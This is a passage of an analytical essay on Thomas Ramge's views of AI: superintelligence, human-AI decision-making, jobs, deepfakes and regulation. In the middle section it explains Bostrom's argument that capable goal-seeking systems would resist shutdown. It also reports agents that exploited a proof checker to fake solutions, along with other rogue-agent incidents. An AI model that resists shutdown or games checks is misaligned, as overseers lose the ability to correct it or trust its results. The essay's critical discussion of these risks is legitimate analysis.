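Ramge makes a better version of this argument in *What Does a Promising Future with AI Look Like?* (2024), a paper he wrote for the think tank Das Progressive Zentrum. He says AI is truly useful for innovation only where it can test its proposals in a simulator. This works for wind turbines, because engineers can calculate their physics, but there is no good simulator of the human body, so new drugs still have to go through the laboratory and clinical trials. In mathematics, proof-checking software can test the proposals instead. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture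 is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a certificate from one such program, Lean. Ramge's argument thus helps explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in medicine, but it implies only that progress will be uneven, not that it has an upper limit.

The weakest reason relies on Gödel's theorem. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot establish its own consistency. According to Zweiffel, Ramge sees this as an obstacle for a digital system that checks itself. But in the line Zweiffel quotes from the book, Ramge only asks whether digital systems can examine rules and themselves as a person with a critical mind does.

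There are two standard replies. The first is that a system can improve without proving anything about itself. Software could make a hundred altered copies of its own program, run them all on the same test problems and keep the one that solves the most. Gödel's theorem does not forbid this kind of trial and error. The second is that the theorem gives people no clear advantage. Nobody has shown that people can reliably tell whether their own reasoning is consistent, which they would have to do to escape the limit.

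In the 2019 interview, Ramge gave the simpler reason that computer scientists know of no technological path to a superhuman "artificial dictator". Sutherland similarly writes in *Who's Afraid of AI?*, a review of the English edition for the American magazine *Foreword Reviews*, that the best researchers cannot imagine even the first steps towards a machine as complex as a brain with 86 billion neurons. But Ramge says that clever machines need not imitate the brain.

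His comparison with flight also weakens his argument. He opens the book with Wilbur Wright's recollection of telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another 50 years. The brothers flew two years later. Ramge told bpb in 2023 that real technological breakthroughs cannot be predicted. If so, the lack of a known path in 2019 was weak evidence about the following decades.

### Goals without consciousness

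A larger problem is that Ramge treats strong AI and superintelligence as the same thing. When he introduces the danger, he asks whether "a strong AI, a superintelligence" will develop that forms an ever better picture of the world and of itself. This makes doubts about machine consciousness look like reasons to doubt the danger. But in Bostrom's argument, a machine that is very good at reaching goals can be dangerous without being conscious.

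The argument starts from the claim that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, including a stupid one. Having more resources makes almost any goal easier to reach, and being switched off makes it harder. A capable enough system would therefore tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if its designers wanted neither. Bostrom's best-known illustration, which the magazine Skeptic retells, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses up its raw materials and then turns everything else into paperclips, including people. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk by a sceptic of such fears, the danger also comes from a machine pursuing its own goals.

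Ramge's explanation of machine learning already contains the main element of Bostrom's argument. Ramge writes that people now give computers goals rather than rules, and the autopilot on the motorway picks actions that serve a goal without any concept of itself. The autopilot doesn't pose the kind of danger Bostrom describes because it can only drive a car. Bostrom's argument becomes relevant as systems get more capable and can act in more ways.

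In 2019 Ramge accepted that people might at some point need switch-off mechanisms for AI, like the safety features of nuclear power plants. The comparison is imperfect because a capable goal-seeking system, unlike a reactor, might plan around its own off switch. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) makes an argument that supports Ramge's view better. He admits that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but counts this among the unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve. Whether he is right depends on how research on control turns out, which no theorem or law of physics determines in advance.

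Zweiffel ends his review by saying that the dangers always come from human laziness or recklessness, since AI has no intentions of its own. This is his wording, but it fits Ramge's view. Events in 2026 make that view less comforting. *100 KI-Agenten von Google* (Stockhausen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind assigned 100 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to prove mathematical statements. One found a gap in the checking system, and 27 minutes later the agents had faked solutions to all the remaining problems. Other agents reported the cheating but could not stop it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October.

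None of this proves that the agents had intentions in the human sense. Google's agents had a goal, and faking the proofs was an easier way to get past the checker than finding them. But a system that pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted can harm people whether or not it has such intentions. Laws against misuse help little in these cases, because the operator may have meant well.

A recent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly supports Ramge. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, in July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their makers did not want. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, which agrees with Ramge's "for now". But its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough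 to cause such harm. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Protection that depends mainly on limited ability weakens as models improve.

### The dangers Ramge ranks higher

According to Zweiffel, Ramge thinks striking forecasts about superintelligence hide a more real problem, the data monopoly he and Mayer-Schönberger had already warned of. In the English edition, he writes that self-improving technology "shuts out competition", and he again proposes the data-sharing mandate as a remedy.

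He also worries about technology that runs people's lives for them. In the mild form, "nanny tech", people carry their phones everywhere and choose to let them answer more and more of life's questions. This danger is harder to measure than a monopoly, because each piece of advice may be useful even as the habit of asking weakens a person's own judgement.

The harsh form is state surveillance, and Ramge's example is China's system of scoring citizens. According to Zweiffel, Ramge writes that most Chinese people accept the scores because they bring considerable benefits as well as penalties. Zweiffel adds his own explanation, that Chinese mythology and Taoism treat chaos as an evil. Both accounts make the system sound more uniform than it is. China has blacklists and local pilot schemes, but no single score for every citizen, and public approval means less in a country where criticising the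 government is risky.

Ramge thinks governments can regulate companies' misuse of AI but cannot be relied on to restrain their own. In a democracy, he told The Experiment, only the people can restrain the government, with the help of strong constitutional institutions. He feared misuse in democracies as well as dictatorships, because populist movements could use the technology to push a free country towards autocracy.

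There is good evidence that human misuse of AI is a serious danger now. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used cheap open models or bought illegal access to better ones. The attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and the agency said ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. This fits Ramge's picture of AI as a powerful tool in the wrong hands.

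Several German researchers share his priorities. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, a Swiss television discussion, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) sees the real dangers in the growing ties between technology companies and the state, and in AI as a technology for sorting people. In hpd's September 2026 interview, *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“*, the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg calls today's AI a dangerous toy in human hands and argues that machines cannot develop real autonomy without roots in a physical and social environment. An article from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, puts law, social values and human control ahead of the singularity, the supposed point at which AI improves itself beyond human reach.

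The German public seems to agree about power. In the survey of about 5,000 people behind the 2024 paper, 77 percent expected AI to make powerful people, companies and institutions even more powerful, and 12 percent disagreed. Only 23 percent thought AI would improve their own lives. Ramge accepts in the paper that these people may be well informed, but he argues that pessimism tends to be self-fulfilling, because a society that does not trust itself to use a technology well will probably not use it. He also makes a moral argument for using AI, writing in *Mensch und Maschine* that if self-driving cars could halve the number of road deaths, people would have a duty to develop them.

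This is a fair argument against giving up on AI, but it does little to show that we shouldn't worry about it. People who expect accidents may build better safeguards, and Ramge himself demands that society weigh the long-term consequences early, which requires someone to take them seriously.

Ramge does not appear to have commented publicly on superintelligence since the 2024 edition. In February 2026 his speakers' agency summed up his work with the sentence "Artificial intelligence cannot do our thinking for us." He ended the 2019 interview with almost the same words.

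## How does Ramge think people should work and decide with AI?

Ramge thinks people should use AI to think better, but should not let it make decisions that depend on values. He told Sleek that "AI" should stand for "augmented intelligence", by which he means using AI to extend human judgment instead of replacing it. He wrote his doctorate on automating decisions, and *Augmented Intelligence* (Ramge, 2020) covers the subject for general readers in about a hundred pages.

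### A decision in six steps

The book starts from the principle in decision research that there are no good decisions, only good and bad ways of making them. Ramge argues that when everything is clear, people are carrying out a logical conclusion rather than deciding. A real decision involves uncertainty and can turn out badly even if someone makes it carefully. He therefore concentrates on the process, which he divides into six steps: describing the problem, defining goals and values, working out options, gathering information, evaluating, and carrying out the decision.

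Ramge's first example is Charles Darwin, who in July 1838, at the age of 29, listed the arguments for and against marriage in his diary. A wife would be company ("better than a dog") and would run the household, but marriage also meant visiting relatives. Benjamin Franklin had popularized such lists a century earlier, along with a method for using them. He crossed out arguments of equal weight on opposite sides, and if one argument for was worth two against, he crossed out all three. Ramge notes that computer scientists would call this a simple algorithm. Darwin crossed nothing out. He looked at his list, could not bear the thought of working alone all his life, and decided to marry.

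Software could do Franklin's crossing-out instantly and flag what Darwin had left off his list, such as what his future wife might want. But it could not determine how many visits to relatives a companion was worth to Darwin. That judgment belongs to the second step, goals and values, and the later calculation depends on it.

Ramge's central claim is that AI will help people make more of their decisions by slow, deliberate reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "System 2", and fewer on impulse. He is more sceptical about prediction. He writes that data can forecast the future only when the future continues the past and present in a straight line, and that the charts politicians watched every day in spring 2020 gave them mostly "Scheinevidenz" ("sham evidence"). People are left to work out what to do when they don't know.

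### Which decisions to automate

Ramge is most specific about the division of work in his 2024 paper for Das Progressive Zentrum, which describes a successful Germany in 2030. In this scenario, software handles routine cases by itself. It corrects an invoice with the sales tax on the wrong line and processes standard applications to public offices, passing only unusual ones to staff.

Algorithms support doctors by assessing X-rays and scans, and the doctor checks whether the result is plausible. The state leaves decisions on social benefits, asylum, residence and prison sentences to people, though officials often have to let a system check their decisions for bias. Suppose an official rejects 30 percent of applications from one district and 15 percent from another, although the applicants' circumstances are alike. The official may never have noticed the gap, but software can find it across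 thousands of files, and the official then has to explain or correct it. Ramge adds that the system must have learned from the right data.

### When people and AI do better together

The weak point of augmented intelligence is the assumption that a person plus a machine will do better than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while content creation tended to show gains. Combining the two improved results when the person alone was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone was better.

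For example, suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and an AI system in 90. The doctor sees the system's answers and overrules 15 of them. This corrects five errors but makes ten right answers wrong, so together they get 85 cases right. That is better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone.

The doctor would need to know when to trust the system. Fritz Becker's dissertation, described in IWM's *Dr. Fritz Becker successfully defends his dissertation* (2025), found that people judge an AI system's competence by trying to simulate its decisions mentally, which takes expertise. Another dissertation, described in the University of St.Gallen's *Organising human-machine interaction differently?* (2024), looked for better designs for human-machine interaction because working with AI often brings less than people hope. Schemmer's *From Competition to Complementarity* (2023) is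 closer to Ramge's view and argues that people and AI can complement each other even where AI could do the task alone.

Good results seem to depend on dividing the cases sensibly. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and only the riskiest went to two. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 under the usual method, and did 44 percent fewer readings. This is strong evidence for Ramge's picture of medicine in 2030.

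His favourite comparison, chess, works less well. He told Sleek that teams of people and computers were "for a long time" superior to computers alone. They no longer are, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

### The case for optimism

Ramge's broadest argument for technology is *On the Brink of Utopia* (2023), written with Rafael Laguna de la Vera of the innovation agency SPRIND. They argue that leap innovations could solve problems such as disease and the shortage of clean energy, but that too much money and talent go into profitable products that improve few lives. They want the state to take more risks on radical inventions and to judge innovation by how many people it helps. AI is especially important to this argument because, as Ramge said in the bpb podcast, it is a basic innovation that can lead to radical ones in many fields. He also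 said there that people can recognise a leap innovation only afterwards. This makes it hard for any agency to choose which ones to finance.

The 2024 paper applies this optimism to AI in Germany. Das Progressive Zentrum commissioned both the paper and the survey behind it, which the polling company Civey carried out online from 24 to 26 May 2024. The 23 percent who expected AI to improve their lives faced 63 percent who did not. Supporters of the pro-business FDP were the most hopeful, at almost half, and those of the far-right AfD the least, at 16 percent. Ramge answered with a story set in November 2030 in which most of the public's fears have turned out to be wrong:

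| Statement about AI | Agree | Disagree | In Ramge's 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will make my daily work easier | 34% | 51% | Software does the tedious office routines |
| It will threaten my job in the long term | 21% | 60% | Employees have not run out of work |
| Pupils will learn better and more with it | 19% | 72% | Learning programs are as absorbing as computer games |
| I expect my doctor to use it | 22% | 68% | Informed patients expect it |
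| Citizens will quickly learn not to be deceived by it | 19% | 75% | Deepfakes have become boring |

The remaining people chose a category that the English edition calls "neutral". The German original, Das Progressive Zentrum's *Wie sieht eine gute Zukunft mit KI aus?*, calls it "Weiß nicht" ("don't know"), which is not the same as having no leaning.

Germans may also be less gloomy than these figures suggest. *Die digitale Spaltung der Gesellschaft* (2024), published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, found cautious openness, without much euphoria or great fear. In its survey, 59 percent expected work to become easier, but the question was about technology and digitalisation in general, so people may have been thinking of something more familiar than AI.

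By "rational technology optimism" Ramge means imagining a good future in enough detail that people can work towards it. He does not call it a forecast. His story about 2030 also includes disappointments: AI has found hardly any radically better medicines, and the railways are slow to automate. But he says every improvement in the story was possible with technology available in 2024. That is an overstatement, since fusion power in the story becomes realistic only because of a scientific breakthrough in 2028.

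The paper discusses AI policy but leaves out the dangers, which is the obvious criticism of it. Ramge replies in a closing note that he knows the dangers and that others discuss them enough. He thinks the current level of scepticism is unhealthy. That justifies the choice of subject, but a government that used the paper as a plan would also need a plan for what could go wrong.

### What Ramge wants the state to do

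Some of Ramge's proposals would cost little. He wants a national app store with safe, high-quality learning programs for everyone from primary school pupils to workers near retirement. He would pay for more AI in schools by cutting subsidies for self-driving cars, since a few hundred million euros will not decide whether German carmakers succeed. He also suggests letting companies deduct more than they spend on IT from their taxable profit, for example 130 percent. A company that spent 100,000 euros and paid tax at 30 percent would then save 39,000 euros in tax instead of 30,000.

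He is harder on the state's own computer systems, which Germany's federal structure spreads across states and municipalities. He wants the next government to centralise federal IT, write off failed projects and run new digital offices beside the old ones until citizens switch. He also wants the state to promise to buy software that does not exist yet, to give start-ups a reason to build it. He recommended a separate digital ministry, and Germany created one in May 2025. He suggests tax breaks for shared data pools and field trials, much gentler measures than the data-sharing mandate from his work with Mayer-Schönberger.

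Ramge's plan for schools depends on what kind of AI pupils get. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish high school maths students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly, but in a later exam without it they scored 17 percent worse than classmates who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. Ramge's AI maths teacher, which finds a student's weaknesses and sets exercises, resembles the second version. But he also told Sleek that students let AI do their tasks and add small mistakes to avoid getting caught, which he cited as a sign of growing AI skills. Students who do this may be learning to use AI, but they probably aren't learning the maths.

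### Jobs and creative work

In the bpb podcast, recorded in 2023, Ramge said that two things would have to happen before work ran out. Machines would have to automate a large part of life, and human creativity, or the wish to do new things, would have to fade. He doubted the second would happen. He said people would use the time they gained to invent new things that only people can do, and more of them would care for the sick and old. Germany was short of craftspeople, carers and good teachers, so he worried more that automation was too slow.

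The argument has a gap, because new wants create jobs for people only if machines cannot meet those wants more cheaply. *AI* (2025), from Das Progressive Zentrum, the think tank that had commissioned Ramge's paper, is more cautious for this reason. Earlier machines mostly took over routine tasks, and workers could move up to jobs that needed more thought, but AI can do some of that thinking too. Ramge's best reply is that Germany is ageing and will have fewer workers anyway, though a redundant office clerk would need training to become a nurse. He accepts that society owes such people alternatives. He was unenthusiastic about a basic income, which he called a charming idea with mixed results that Germany may not need, given its existing safety nets.

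He also cited a 2013 Oxford study to show that pessimists had been wrong. He said it predicted that 50 percent of activities in America could be automated, and that fortunately this had not happened. The study, *The Future of Employment* by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. But Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, so high employment ten years later does not refute them. They also counted creative and social intelligence, the same abilities Ramge relies on, among the main obstacles to automation.

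The evidence from 2025 supports Ramge on total employment, but less so for young people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful and found no measurable effect on pay or hours. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8 percent of workers, such as teachers who now check homework for AI use, but these are not really the creative work Ramge had in mind. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces tasks, not where it supports workers. This fits Ramge's distinction between replacing and supporting workers, but employers decide which of these AI is used for.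 Both studies also describe weaker AI than companies have now.

In the later interview with Sleek, Ramge conceded that AI would soon do the post-production of films and podcasts with one click, and that "people will lose their jobs – there's no denying it." He said much web design and screenwriting only varied known patterns, so AI could automate the mediocre part. He had already said in 2023 that real creativity was more than reproducing the known, but he now accepts that much paid creative work falls short of that standard. He expects people with AI to compete with people without it. But if one designer with AI can do the work of three, two of the three will lose their jobs unless customers order three times as much, even if all three use the tools well.

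### Robots, empathy and deepfakes

Ramge told bpb that robotics was not advancing very fast and that robot mowers and vacuum cleaners had got furthest in everyday life. This was fair in 2023 but is becoming dated, because the gap between software and robots has narrowed. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. At that rate, a robot handling 500 parts a day would still fail 20 times, and homes are less orderly than factories.

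He was firmer about empathy, saying that simulated empathy is not real empathy and that he pitied anyone who thought a machine could be their best friend. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that readers rated AI's written replies to people in distress as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers. Ramge may well be right about what empathy is, since this does not show that the AI felt anything. But some people may be satisfied with the simulation, which weakens the assumption that caring work is safe because machines cannot feel.

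Ramge has become much calmer about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) since he named mass manipulation as his worst nightmare in the Goethe-Institut questionnaire. By 2023 he thought people would quickly stop believing deepfakes, and he compared them with spam, which once made up 80 percent of email. But filters solved most of the spam problem without people having to get better at spotting it.

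People are still bad at spotting deepfakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* and found that people were right about 56 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, although training and technical aids helped. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80 percent of the time.

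Distrusting recordings in general may not be enough, though Ramge could answer that it is all people need to do. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake confession and told them it was fake, but many still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt. If people distrust all recordings, a politician caught on a genuine one can also call it a deepfake.

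### Less regulation, but more rules on data?

Ramge told Sleek that hardly anyone in the start-up scene believes Europe's AI regulation promotes innovation, and that less of it "would release more momentum." He also supports a data-sharing mandate. He had said in the bpb podcast that state regulation often works badly, but that the market works only if the state ensures competition, either by breaking up monopolies or by opening their data. The two positions are consistent as far as competition is concerned, because a data-sharing mandate burdens dominant firms and helps start-ups, while general AI rules can burden start-ups too.

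They fit less well with the rest of his thinking. Das Progressive Zentrum cites his book *Postdigital* when it calls for transparency requirements and open data to protect users from assistants that serve someone else's interests. The 2030 he imagines also depends on the state never leaving decisions about benefits or asylum to a machine. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems used for such decisions as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. In the interview he did not say which rules he would drop. If this one went, only the "consensus" he describes in the story would keep those decisions with people.
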